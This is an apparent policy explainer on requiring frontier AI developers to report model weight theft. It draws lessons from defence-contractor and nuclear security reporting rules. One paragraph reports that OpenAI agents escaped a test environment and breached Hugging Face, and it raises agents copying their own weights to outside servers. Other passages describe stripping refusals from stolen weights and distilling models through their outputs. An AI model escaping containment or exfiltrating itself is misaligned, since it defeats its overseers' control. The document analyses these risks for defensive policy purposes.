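# Mandatory reporting of model weight theft and security incidents by frontier AI developers

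## Why the theft of model weights is a reporting problem

A duty to report model weight theft requires the developers of the most capable AI models to tell a government authority when someone has copied a model without permission. These frontier developers are companies that train models using more computing operations than a legal threshold, which most US laws and bills set at 10^26. Some governments already require them to report serious safety incidents, and several bills would add model theft even if nobody has yet been harmed. Defence contractors and nuclear operators have comparable duties. The difficulty specific to AI is that the copy already exists by the time anyone files a report, and nobody can take it back. The value of the duty therefore depends entirely on what an early and informative report allows others to do.

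### What the thief gets

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model produces useful output, and they contain whatever the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, calls them an AI company's "crown jewels" because they condense the data, algorithms and computing time that make a model expensive to build. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which an attacker might infer from the weights.

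Customers of a closed model never hold its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log what they ask, filter dangerous answers, limit use, close accounts and fix a flaw for everyone at once. None of these controls apply to someone who runs a copy on other machines. The AI company Magic acknowledges in a policy that its protections are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession." The policy is excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

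Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A stolen copy keeps this safeguard, but the safeguard is fragile because refusal training changes the same weights that hold everything else, and further training can change them again. If a thief trains the copy on examples in which a model answers harmful requests, the refusals fade. Researchers have done this with open-weight models, which anyone may download, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that a thief could then distribute the modified model at scale.

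A partial exception is a model whose developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, because retraining then has less to unlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such filtering as up to ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used some techniques of this general kind in its open gpt-oss models and reported that hostile retraining did not raise them to its high-risk thresholds. But OpenAI planned to release those models, and a developer that expects to keep a model on its own servers has less reason to take these precautions.

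### A theft that leaves the original behind

The theft of model weights is harder to notice than most thefts because nothing goes missing. The developer's own copy keeps working, customers notice nothing, and the only evidence may be traces in access logs and network records. Frontier models run to terabytes, which makes theft a little easier to detect. RAND expects a transfer that large to be easier to monitor than the theft of a small secret, but someone still has to be watching the connection the thief uses.

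A thief can also make and share more copies of the weights, which the developer cannot undo. The nearest precedent is the deliberate publication of weights. Hosting platforms can take a published model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep it and post it again. A foreign intelligence service might instead use the model secretly for a year, and the developer could not undo that either.

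The harm from a stolen model may fall on someone other than its developer. The model might help someone attack a hospital's computers months later, even if the hospital never dealt with the developer. The developer also loses, since a rival may catch up on years of its work. But if the thief stays quiet, the developer may never feel that loss, and its private reasons for investigating and telling others are weaker than the public's interest in its doing so. RAND similarly argues that, in security generally, one company's idiosyncratic view of its risks can have consequences far beyond the company.

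The basic case for telling a government about a theft is that the people at risk do not know about it, and the company that does cannot protect them by itself. Governments also have classified intelligence about hackers that AI developers lack, so officials might recognise an intruder the company's staff cannot identify, or notice that the same group has broken into two companies. Reporting does not recover the weights, and a late report with little detail may leave officials with no obvious next step, so the rules on when to report and what to include matter a great deal.

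Model weights suit a legal duty to report better than most AI secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, contrasts them with the research ideas behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and can be leaked in a brief conversation. A legislator can define the unauthorized copying of a particular digital object much more easily than the moment at which an idea leaked.

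### Three events that are not weight theft

Theft of model weights can be confused, first, with theft of customer data. Stealing chat records or passwords harms the people they belong to, who can change a password or watch for fraud, but it does not give the thief the model. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. That exposure alone would not make the breach a theft of frontier weights.

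In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The imitator ends up with different weights and has to pay for the training. The developer can often see the queries and block the accounts, but *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) notes that imitators can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop.

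The line between stealing a model's weights and copying the model through its outputs is not always clear. RAND counts mimicry of a model among the risks it studies, and lists distillation as a way of attacking weights. It also lists model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct its parameters. A statute that refers only to "theft" would leave companies to guess whether to report distillation or extraction. Here, exfiltration means that the weights themselves leave the developer's control without authorization.

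Weight theft can also be confused with an AI agent's escape from a test environment. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026) reports that the intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI models that had escaped such a test. An agent can escape while its weights stay on the developer's hardware, because it acts by sending commands over a network. The escape would also be a weight theft if the agent copied its own weights to an outside server, which Magic's policy already treats as a threat. After the breach, US congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. That phrase could cover every event described here, so a law would need a narrower definition or separate rules for each type of event.

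### The public record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier developer's closed model weights as of December 2025, and news coverage through December 2026 adds no confirmed case.

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. The reports it cites concern Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases the company had already given the weights to selected outsiders, so the leak did not require breaking into its servers.

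Several incidents came close enough to weight theft to cause alarm. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, though it describes the group only using the model, not copying it. It also recalls a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages. In October, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports the charge but does not connect it with stolen weights. That same month, thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #192* described how red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) got into Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in third-party software. He thought such testers and other well-meaning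 hackers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, and he did not expect that luck to last.

The clean record offers little reassurance. Sophisticated intruders often go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. There may have been no thefts, or companies may have missed some or kept quiet about them. A reporting duty can make companies disclose what they know, but it cannot by itself reveal a theft that nobody has detected.

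### Who might steal weights, and who could stop them

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each level can probably stop attackers of the matching class. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort, and SL3 crime syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, which the top nations can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 should stop the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security and SL4 requires four. SL5 requires eight, and the weights must stay on a completely isolated network except for production use. RAND judged in 2024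 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Outsiders mostly have to guess where developers stand on this scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3. The author of an undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2, accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2, and finds xAI's claim to withstand motivated non-state thieves very implausible. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that companies do not publish their actual levels and that some weights are still stored on researchers' own laptops. That would not meet RAND's benchmark for SL2, which requires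 weights to be kept only on servers.

The companies' own policies show the same gap. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered protection of weights against criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not against a state that singled out Anthropic. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 only for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt it together. Work on stronger defences has started. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in May, and OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, according to The Indian Express. But if the outside estimates are even roughly right, current defences are least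 likely to stop the attackers best able to exploit a stolen model. Governments should plan for the possibility that prevention fails.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people tend to conflate. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Suppose one of them finds an intruder in the system that stores its weights. Information sharing is telling other developers about the intruder's technique so they can check their own systems. It is usually voluntary and continuous, with information going in several directions. Incident reporting is notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It usually goes one way, and a law can require it. Incident response is the urgent work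 of shutting out the intruder, finding out what they took and limiting the damage.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mandate to report does not create the capacity to respond, and that broad triggers could bury serious cases under trivial ones. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the concern about trivial reports is fair. Weight theft, however, can be hard to sort into mandatory and voluntary reports. When an intruder has reached the weights and the logs are incomplete, the company may not know whether the weights were stolen, and a purely voluntary channel could leave the government unaware of the incident.

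Any reporting duty has seven working parts:

- The trigger is the event that creates the duty, together with how certain the company must be that it happened.
- The clock is the time allowed for the report and the moment from which that time runs.
- The contents are the facts that the first notice must include and those that can follow in supplemental reports.
- The recipient is the office that takes the report, along with any other agencies to which that office may pass it.
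- Protections keep the report confidential and may include a use restriction, a rule that limits how authorities can use it against the company that filed it.
- Penalties apply to companies that report late, falsely or not at all.
- The response is what the recipient does next, and what it has the staff and legal powers to do.

A weakness in one part of a reporting rule can make another part ineffective. For example, a 24-hour reporting deadline achieves little if the 24 hours start only when the company has proof of theft, because finding that proof may take months.

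## The 72-hour reporting rule for defence contractors

Companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information for the US military must report a network intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it. This duty comes from a standard contract term, clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rulebook. As with model weights, a foreign state can copy the protected files and leave the originals in place. The clause has also been in force long enough for auditors to have measured how companies behave under it. CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure, and some AI laws and bills use the same 72-hour period.

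The current clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), kept its number and 72-hour deadline when the government rewrote its acquisition rules. JD Supra's summary of the reorganized rules, *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, also lists it among those that stayed the same. The policy surrounding the clause is now in a new section, 240.370. That section appears in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) last revised in July 2026, after a June revision.

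### Which contractors and which information

Contracting officers must put the clause in all defence contracts, including those for commercial products, except contracts solely for off-the-shelf goods. But the reporting duty rarely applies unless the company holds "covered defense information". This is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to safeguard, such as technical data with a military use. It must also be linked to the contract, either because the department supplied it and identified it as protected, or because the contractor collected, developed, used or stored it in doing the work. A contractor's drawing of a missile part would normally qualify, but its designs for a civilian product would not.

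Any unclassified system that stores, processes or transmits this information is a "covered contractor information system". Contractors must report intrusions that affect such a system or the information on it. The clause also requires them to report intrusions that affect their ability to provide "operationally critical support" (the airlift, sealift and logistics that the armed forces need in a crisis), regardless of which files the intruder reached.

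### From discovery to damage assessment

Suppose that on a Monday morning, a company that makes missile parts finds an unfamiliar administrator account on the server that holds its drawings. It must first decide whether this is a "cyber incident", which the rule defines as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information. A "compromise" includes a violation of a system's security policy in which someone "may" have copied information to unauthorized media. The company therefore does not need to know that anyone took the drawings, and an intruder's account on that server very probably qualifies as a cyber incident.

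The 72 hours start at discovery, which the clause does not define. If Monday morning counts as the time of discovery, the company has until Thursday morning to report through DIBNet, the department's web portal. Reporting requires a special digital certificate, and a company without one must get it within the same 72 hours. The form has fields for the effect on covered information, the success or failure of the intrusion, and the military programmes involved.

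Meanwhile, the company must look for evidence of compromise by identifying the affected computers, servers, accounts and specific data, then checking other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. The clause sets no deadline for this review and does not expressly require a second report with the results, even if the company's first notice had few details and it learns a month later that drawings were stolen.

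The department can still gather the facts itself. If the company isolates malicious software, it must send a sample to the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which also handles the incident reports. It must preserve images of the affected systems (complete copies of their contents), along with relevant monitoring data and recordings of network traffic, for at least 90 days after reporting. This gives the department time to request the material or decline it. On request, the company must also provide further information or equipment for forensic analysis. These powers are valuable when it is unclear whether files left the company's systems, but there will be no traffic recordings to preserve if the company never recorded its outgoing traffic.

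As a last step, the department may choose to assess the damage using the evidence the company preserved. This assessment examines the loss to the military. It is separate from repairing the company's network and can be worth doing long after the intruder has gone.

Contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors whose work involves covered information or critical support. A subcontractor reports directly to the department and gives the company above it the incident number, but does not have to hand over the report. A contractor that stores covered information with an outside cloud provider must make sure the provider complies with the same terms on reporting, preservation and access. This requirement would matter to any AI developer that keeps weights on rented servers.

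### Reporting without proof or confession

The rule covers potential harm because signs of an intruder usually appear before evidence of what the intruder did. If contractors had to report only confirmed thefts, the department would miss the period when logs are fresh and other contractors can still check for the same intruder. The drawback is that the department receives early reports that do not establish whether anything was stolen.

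The new policy section also provides that a report must not "by itself" count as evidence that the contractor failed to provide adequate security. The clause that requires reporting also requires contractors to meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, so without this provision every report could look like an admission of breach of contract. The contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging the contractor's compliance, and then treat the incident as one part of an overall assessment.

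The provision is fair to companies facing the best attackers, since RAND doubted that anyone could yet keep out the most capable states. But it does not prevent the department from acting if the investigation shows that a contractor never installed the safeguards it had promised. Companies with poor security therefore still have some reason not to report an incident, though those with good security have little reason to fear doing so.

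### Two reports from 80 companies

US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM) moves American troops and equipment around the world and depends heavily on private airlines and shipping lines. In 2010 it began adding its own reporting clause to contracts, and it may have been the first part of the Defense Department to do so. The clause eventually covered more than 80 companies. By August 2013 TRANSCOM had received two reports, both from companies that did not think their contracts required them to report.

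The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, released in 2014, identified about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events at contractors in the year from June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by "advanced persistent threats", the term for sophisticated attackers who often work for governments. Investigators attributed all of these intrusions to China, and Transportation Command knew of only two of them.

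To find out why, the committee questioned 11 contractors about the first months of 2013. Eight knew of no intrusions, which the committee did not take as proof that there had been none. The other three listed 32 intrusions, of which 11 involved advanced persistent threats, and the command had heard about one of these.

The wording of the clause explains much of the failure to report. TRANSCOM meant it to cover any unauthorized access to a system that held defence data, but none of the contractors that discussed it with the committee had read it that way. One airline thought it had to report only if the intruder affected the data, such as by removing or corrupting it. An IT company believed the duty covered only a single network run by its subcontractor, then discovered during the inquiry that it also kept contract documents on its own systems. Another IT company, which suffered 24 of the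 32 intrusions, had a contract that listed the reporting clause as an option, which TRANSCOM had never exercised.

Under the clause, companies also had to report intrusions that appeared to come from an advanced persistent threat, but some could not tell which ones did. One contractor said its evidence did not show who was behind four intrusions, and the Defense Department later told the committee that advanced persistent threats were responsible for them. When a reporting duty depends on the attacker's identity, companies have to judge something that intelligence agencies are better placed to determine.

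Even the command's own reading left a serious gap, because it covered only systems that held or carried defence data at the time. An airline that flew few military missions in peacetime would hold little of this data, so an intruder could break into its commercial network without triggering a report and still be there when a war made the airline essential. The committee calculated that airlines with almost no military flying in 2011 supplied over 57 percent, by the command's valuation, of the long-range international passenger capacity pledged for emergencies. Today's clause partly fills this gap by covering incidents that affect operationally critical support, but an intruder who is only watching and waiting may not yet affect that support.

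Better reporting by companies would have solved only part of the problem, because other government agencies already knew about nearly all of the 20 intrusions. Two of those agencies, the Defense Security Service and the Air Force's investigators, needed the FBI's permission to share what the FBI had told them, and neither asked. TRANSCOM had not given the agencies a list of the contractors it wanted to hear about. When it sent one to the FBI and the Air Force investigators in January 2014, the list named 80 companies without marking the critical ones. The committee found no rule that would have stopped the defence agencies from telling TRANSCOM about the intrusions.

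After the inquiry, Transcom said it would require contractors to report any suspected breach, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014).

### The record since 2015

The Pentagon-wide clause has at least produced more reports. Earlier versions protected only controlled technical information. In 2015 the department extended the clause to the wider class of covered defense information, and contractors filed over 1,500 mandatory reports by the end of 2021, along with 4,371 voluntary ones. These figures come from *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

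From a sample of the mandatory reports, GAO estimated that companies filed 51 percent of them more than four days after discovery and 20 percent more than 20 days after. The legal limit is three days, but the records didn't include the hour, so the auditors allowed an extra day. The estimates have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points. They cover only companies that eventually reported, so they can't be used to tell how many intrusions went unreported.

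The true delays may be longer than the reported figures. DC3 officials told GAO that some companies count an incident as discovered only once an internal review has confirmed it, which can postpone a report by several weeks. If such a company then files within three days, its report appears on time in the statistics. The lack of a definition of discovery therefore weakens both the deadline and the evidence of whether companies meet it.

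In an estimated 55 percent of reports, the company did not know whether the attempted intrusion had succeeded, and in 21 percent it did not know whether the intruder had affected covered information. Such gaps are to be expected when companies must report before they have all the facts. It is more worrying that only about 11 percent of reports had a follow-up. DC3's analysts spent a lot of time asking companies for details, and the companies did not always answer.

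Contractors in GAO's discussion groups thought three days was reasonable for a first notice, as long as it wasn't expected to contain much information. DC3 officials said complete information was generally more useful to them than a fast report, with exceptions such as an intrusion that stops a contractor from supporting the military. A clause that requires both a quick notice and an update by a set date would avoid forcing a choice between speed and completeness.

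The SolarWinds case shows that companies may not report incidents even when the definition is broad. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which customers then installed. According to DC3 officials, several defence companies found the malware on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or seen data leave. A Russian back door on a system that holds defence information is surely a "potentially adverse effect", but the companies waited for signs of actual harm, much as TRANSCOM's airline contractor had done years earlier.

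DC3 has no power to enforce the deadline. That responsibility falls to the contracting officer for each company's contract, who is often not the person who notices that a report is late. GAO recommended that the department find ways to get fuller and faster reports. The department responded with briefings for contractors, starting in May 2023, and free security services for eligible companies. GAO closed the recommendation based on these steps, without citing new figures on late reports. The July 2026 policy still counts the 72 hours from discovery without defining the term.

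The department has made more visible progress in sharing reports internally. In 2022 GAO found that the teams monitoring contractors' connections to military networks did not tell DC3 about the incidents they detected, a failure much like TRANSCOM's. DC3 now briefs other agencies on mandatory reports twice a week.

Checks on contractors' security remain weak. *GAO Says DOD Should Better Assess Contractors' Cyber Risk* (Setty, 2026) describes a March audit which found that the department had not done enough to examine whether its hundreds of thousands of contractors follow its cybersecurity rules. Four months later the department suspended the next phase of its contractor certification scheme, though it still allows its buyers to require self-assessments. Weak checks also affect reporting, because a company that does not monitor its systems will discover fewer intrusions and so have to report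 fewer.

### Would the clause cover a stolen model?

The 72-hour rule applies through defence contracts, so it binds only the companies that sign them. A frontier developer with no defence work does not have to report to the Pentagon, and one that dislikes the terms can decline the work. The department's leverage over its contractors comes largely from being their customer. To require reports from every frontier developer, lawmakers would need to pass a statute and have an authority that can enforce the deadline directly.

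Identifying the protected files should be easier for weights than it was for defence information. TRANSCOM's contractors lost track of documents scattered across several networks, whereas a developer knows which files contain its model, though it still has to track every copy, including any on researchers' laptops. Ownership is the harder problem, because the weights are the developer's own commercial property. The government has an obvious claim to hear about the loss of covered defense information, which contractors hold for its purposes. A law on weights would have to justify mandatory reporting by the danger to other people.

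Damage assessment is the part of the defence rule that transfers least well to AI developers. When someone steals missile drawings, the Defense Department knows the missile and can judge what an enemy would learn. TRANSCOM told the Senate committee that it would form a planning team to consider the risk to operations if an intrusion affected its data. When someone steals an AI model, the developer knows most about what the model can do, and the possible victims have no connection to the developer or the government office that takes the report. To assess the damage, officials would either have to test a copy themselves or learn from the developer which version was stolen, how it performed in safety tests and whether the thief also has the software needed to run it. The clause's duties to preserve evidence and give access would be worth borrowing for this purpose and extending to the model's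 test results.

Some weights may already fall under the clause, which lists data sets and executable code as examples of technical information but does not mention weights. A general-purpose commercial model is harder to fit under the clause because the information must be subject to government controls. The Department of War defines such "controlled unclassified information" as material that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. GAO notes that the category excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from the government nor was made for it. A model trained for ordinary customers therefore does not become controlled information when a military officer later subscribes to it.

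A model that a contractor adapts for a weapons programme using controlled data is much more likely to fall under the clause. The clause could also apply indirectly, because it covers intrusions into a system as well as losses of the information on it. Based on the clause's wording, the main cases are as follows.

| What the thief copies | Must the developer report it under the clause? |
|---|---|
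| A commercial model, from a system with no covered defense information | No |
| A commercial model, from an unclassified system that also holds covered defense information | Yes, because the intrusion affected that system |
| A model adapted for a defence contract, if the government restricts its circulation | Probably, because the weights themselves may be covered |
| A model sold under a contract solely for off-the-shelf items | No, because that contract does not contain the clause |
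| A model held only on a classified network | No, because the clause covers unclassified systems |

Whether a developer must report the theft of a commercial model under this clause therefore depends on what else is stored with it. If a developer sensibly kept its military work on a separate system, the clause would not require it to report the theft of everything on its main research cluster. The same gap existed for TRANSCOM's airlines, whose most important asset was on a network that held no defence data.

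Developers cleared to handle classified material must also promptly report actual, probable or possible espionage to the agency that oversees their security, even when it happens on an unclassified system. Guidance from 2013, which the Senate Armed Services Committee quotes, limits this duty to activity that threatens classified information, systems or programmes. A theft of commercial weights might qualify if the intruder could also have reached the company's classified work, but probably would not if the weights and the classified work were properly separated.

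## Security event reports from nuclear sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear sites and requires them to report security events by telephone, with deadlines that depend on how urgent the event is. A power plant under attack has 15 minutes to call. A plant that catches someone trying to climb its fence has four hours, and one that quickly posts a guard beside a broken alarm may only have to record the fault in a log. Most of these deadlines are far shorter than the Pentagon's 72 hours. Nuclear sites must also regularly count the material they hold, which can reveal a theft that nobody noticed.

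Until 2023, sites had one hour to report any physical security event, regardless of its importance. The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced that deadline with graded ones, which usually gave sites more time. In March 2026, the NRC extended the system to advanced reactors that it licenses under new regulations.

### Deadlines from 15 minutes to 24 hours

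Nuclear sites report security events under three sets of rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* covers physical security, and the table follows its August 2026 text. *Cyber security event notifications* covers computer attacks. *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* covers the loss or theft of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and the kinds of uranium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The table lists the main events at fixed sites and omits shipments, which have similar deadlines.

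| Type | Event | Call the NRC within | Written report within 60 days | Log entry within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | An attack that is under way or imminent, or an official warning of one within 12 hours | 15 minutes | Yes | No |
| Physical | Reason to believe that someone has stolen nuclear material or badly damaged the site, or has tried or threatened to; an official warning of an attack more than 12 hours away | 1 hour | Yes | No |
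| Physical | An intruder or contraband that gets in, or an attempt; a guard's missing weapon; a newly found weakness that could defeat the site's defences | 4 hours | Yes | No |
| Physical | A security fault that could let someone in and that the site did not cover in time; minor tampering | 8 hours | Yes | No |
| Physical | Suspicious activity, such as surveillance | 4 hours | No | No |
| Physical | A security fault that the site covered in time; lost ammunition | No call | No | Yes |
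| Cyber | An attack that harmed a safety, security or emergency function | 1 hour | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber | An attack that could have harmed such a function; a suspected attack by someone with authorized access | 4 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber | Signs that someone is gathering intelligence for an attack or planning one | 8 hours | No | Yes |
| Cyber | A weakness in the site's cybersecurity programme | No call | No | Yes |
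| Material | Any loss, theft or attempted theft of special nuclear material, if the site holds one gram or more | 1 hour | Only if the physical security rules also apply | No |

The physical security rule on theft requires a site to report as soon as it has "reason to believe" that someone has stolen material or tried to. Staff who find a cut lock and an empty container therefore cannot wait for a full stock-take before they report it. The rule on missing material also covers losses with no sign of theft.

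The cyber rules are a limited model for weight theft because their two fastest tiers mostly cover damage, or potential damage, to the systems that keep a reactor safe and guarded. An intruder who copies files without harming anything is more likely to fall into the eight-hour tier for intelligence gathering, which requires no written report. However, sites have four hours to report a suspected cyberattack by someone with authorized access, even if the attack could not have done any harm. Other rules cover theft of classified documents.

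### One report, from the fence to the file

If guards at a nuclear power plant see armed people cutting through the outer fence, the 15 minutes begin when the guards start the response set out in the site's security plan. That moment is easier to identify than the undefined "discovery" in the Pentagon's clause, because the plant's staff will know when they sent guards to the fence. An AI law could similarly start the reporting period when a developer activates its incident response plan, though a developer might then delay activating it.

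The plant may call the local police first if it needs immediate help. It must then call the NRC's Headquarters Operations Center, which is staffed around the clock. The caller need only give the plant's name, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or over. The caller can use any telephone and, in an emergency, can discuss sensitive security details on an ordinary line. If the secure line has failed, the plant must still call on time but leave out anything classified.

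After the first call, the NRC can ask the plant to keep a line open, staffed by someone who knows the site's security or operations. The plant may first finish urgent work to make the reactor safe, and it must call again if it learns anything significant. The NRC also sends warnings to plants, so a call from one plant can lead it to alert others. A plant doesn't have to call if it has raised its defences because of an NRC warning.

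If the armed people turn out to be lost hunters, the plant can withdraw its report by phone and explain why. If it does this before sending the written report, it doesn't have to send one. This works well with a short deadline, because a company that can easily correct a false alarm has less reason to wait for certainty before reporting.

Otherwise the written report is due within 60 days of the call. It must explain the event clearly to a reader who knows nuclear security but not that plant. It must also say when the event happened and when it was discovered, so the NRC can see how long a problem went unnoticed. The report must cover the root cause, any human error, earlier events of the same kind and the steps taken to prevent another. If significant facts emerge later, the plant must submit a complete revised report. The Pentagon's clause has no fixed second step like this written report.

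Inspectors provide the last check, and the NRC may soon rely on them more. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would end the written reports that follow 15-minute and 8-hour calls. The NRC argues that after an attack its staff would go to the site promptly and document the event themselves. For the less serious events in the eight-hour tier, inspectors could follow up on their next routine visit. This would save sites some work, but the NRC would have to wait for that visit to learn why a fault went uncorrected. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commissioners also voted in April that, by 2028, plant operators will run the mock attacks that test their guards, and the NRC will observe instead of leading them.

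An AI regulator that adopted the shorter paperwork would also need inspectors. Without them, the written report might be the government's only full account of a theft.

### Why nuclear sites have minutes

A 15-minute reporting deadline is useful only if someone can act on the report immediately, as people can at a nuclear plant. Current rules require at least ten armed responders to defend the site, and local police can join them. The operations centre can learn over the open line whether the attackers have reached the reactor, while other plants still have time to lock their gates.

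The NRC also sets the deadline by how soon help would be needed. A site that receives an official warning of an attack within the next 12 hours must notify the NRC within 15 minutes, or within an hour if the attack is expected later. An alarm fault that an inspector could examine next month can be reported within eight hours.

Nuclear sites have one hour to report a theft because police can search for stolen plutonium, and the area they must search grows with every hour. Once a thief has finished copying a model's weights, police have no comparable area to search. The developer might still stop a transfer in progress, but its engineers can cut the connection sooner than they can explain the problem to an official.

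An immediate call about weight theft could still help if the intruder were attacking several developers at once. The official who took the call could warn the others to check or disconnect their systems, if they had the developers' phone numbers and permission to call them. If nobody would read the report until Monday, a one-hour deadline would only take engineers away from responding to the intrusion.

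### Failed attempts, small faults and suspicious visitors

The nuclear rules cover many events in which nobody steals or damages anything. Sites have four hours to report an attempt to enter a protected area, whether or not it succeeds. The same deadline applies when they discover a weakness that could defeat their defences, even if no attacker has found it. Many of these events are near misses, the kind of event that the Frontier Model Forum would mostly leave AI companies to share voluntarily with each other.

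How a site reports a smaller fault depends on how quickly it covers the gap. If a fence sensor fails and the site posts a guard within the time its security plan allows, it records the fault in a log within 24 hours. If it doesn't post a guard in time, and someone could have got in unseen, it must call the NRC within eight hours. This gives sites a reason to fix problems quickly, and the NRC doesn't get a call for every failed sensor.

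The log stays at the site, either on its own or as part of the site's repair-tracking system. Staff must record the cause of each fault and whether an earlier fix failed, so they can spot a sensor that breaks every winter or a procedure that guards keep getting wrong. The NRC learns of these problems only when its inspectors read the log. The main drawback of keeping minor events out of the central reports is that a pattern spread thinly across ten sites could go unnoticed.

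Sites do report suspicious activity to the centre. Examples include drones that seem to be surveying a site, or a stranger who asks workers about its guards. The site has four hours from discovery to decide whether the activity is suspicious and to report it, first to local police, then the FBI, then the NRC. If aircraft are involved, it must also tell the local control tower. Sites do not have to report activity they judge innocent.

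The reasoning is that attackers usually gather information about a target before they strike, which gives the police a chance to stop them. A drone over one plant may mean little, but the same drone over three plants in a week would mean more, and only an agency that receives reports from all three can connect the sightings. AI developers face similar approaches, such as a fake recruiter who asks engineers at several companies where they store their models, which any one company might reasonably dismiss as a nuisance.

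### Trouble with the new tiers

The NRC's June proposal shows that the industry struggled to apply the 2023 rules, though we can't tell from the regulations how often sites meet the tight deadlines. Companies asked for exemptions and complained about the meaning of certain terms, the timing of some calls and the procedure for contacting control towers. The NRC revised three guidance documents in 2024, discussed the remaining problems with the industry in July 2025, and proposed changing the rules a year later.

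These companies had full-time security staff and a long-standing duty to report. AI developers would start with less practice, and under a graded system they would have to choose the right tier in the middle of an intrusion. Detailed lists of events can also leave things out. The one-hour list covers the theft of spent fuel from a shipment but does not name its theft from a site. The June proposal would correct this omission.

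Reporting between countries is looser. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps an Incident and Trafficking Database of lost, stolen and illegally traded nuclear and other radioactive material, to which governments contribute voluntarily. Its totals depend on what governments detect and choose to disclose, as well as on how many incidents occur. A country that reports many incidents may be more candid than others or better at detecting them. An international register of stolen AI models would have the same limitation if states could choose what to report.

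### Counting uranium and counting copies

Reporting rules work only after someone has noticed a problem. Nuclear sites have another way to notice, called material accounting. They record every receipt, transfer and disposal, then measure what is actually there and compare the two:

inventory difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

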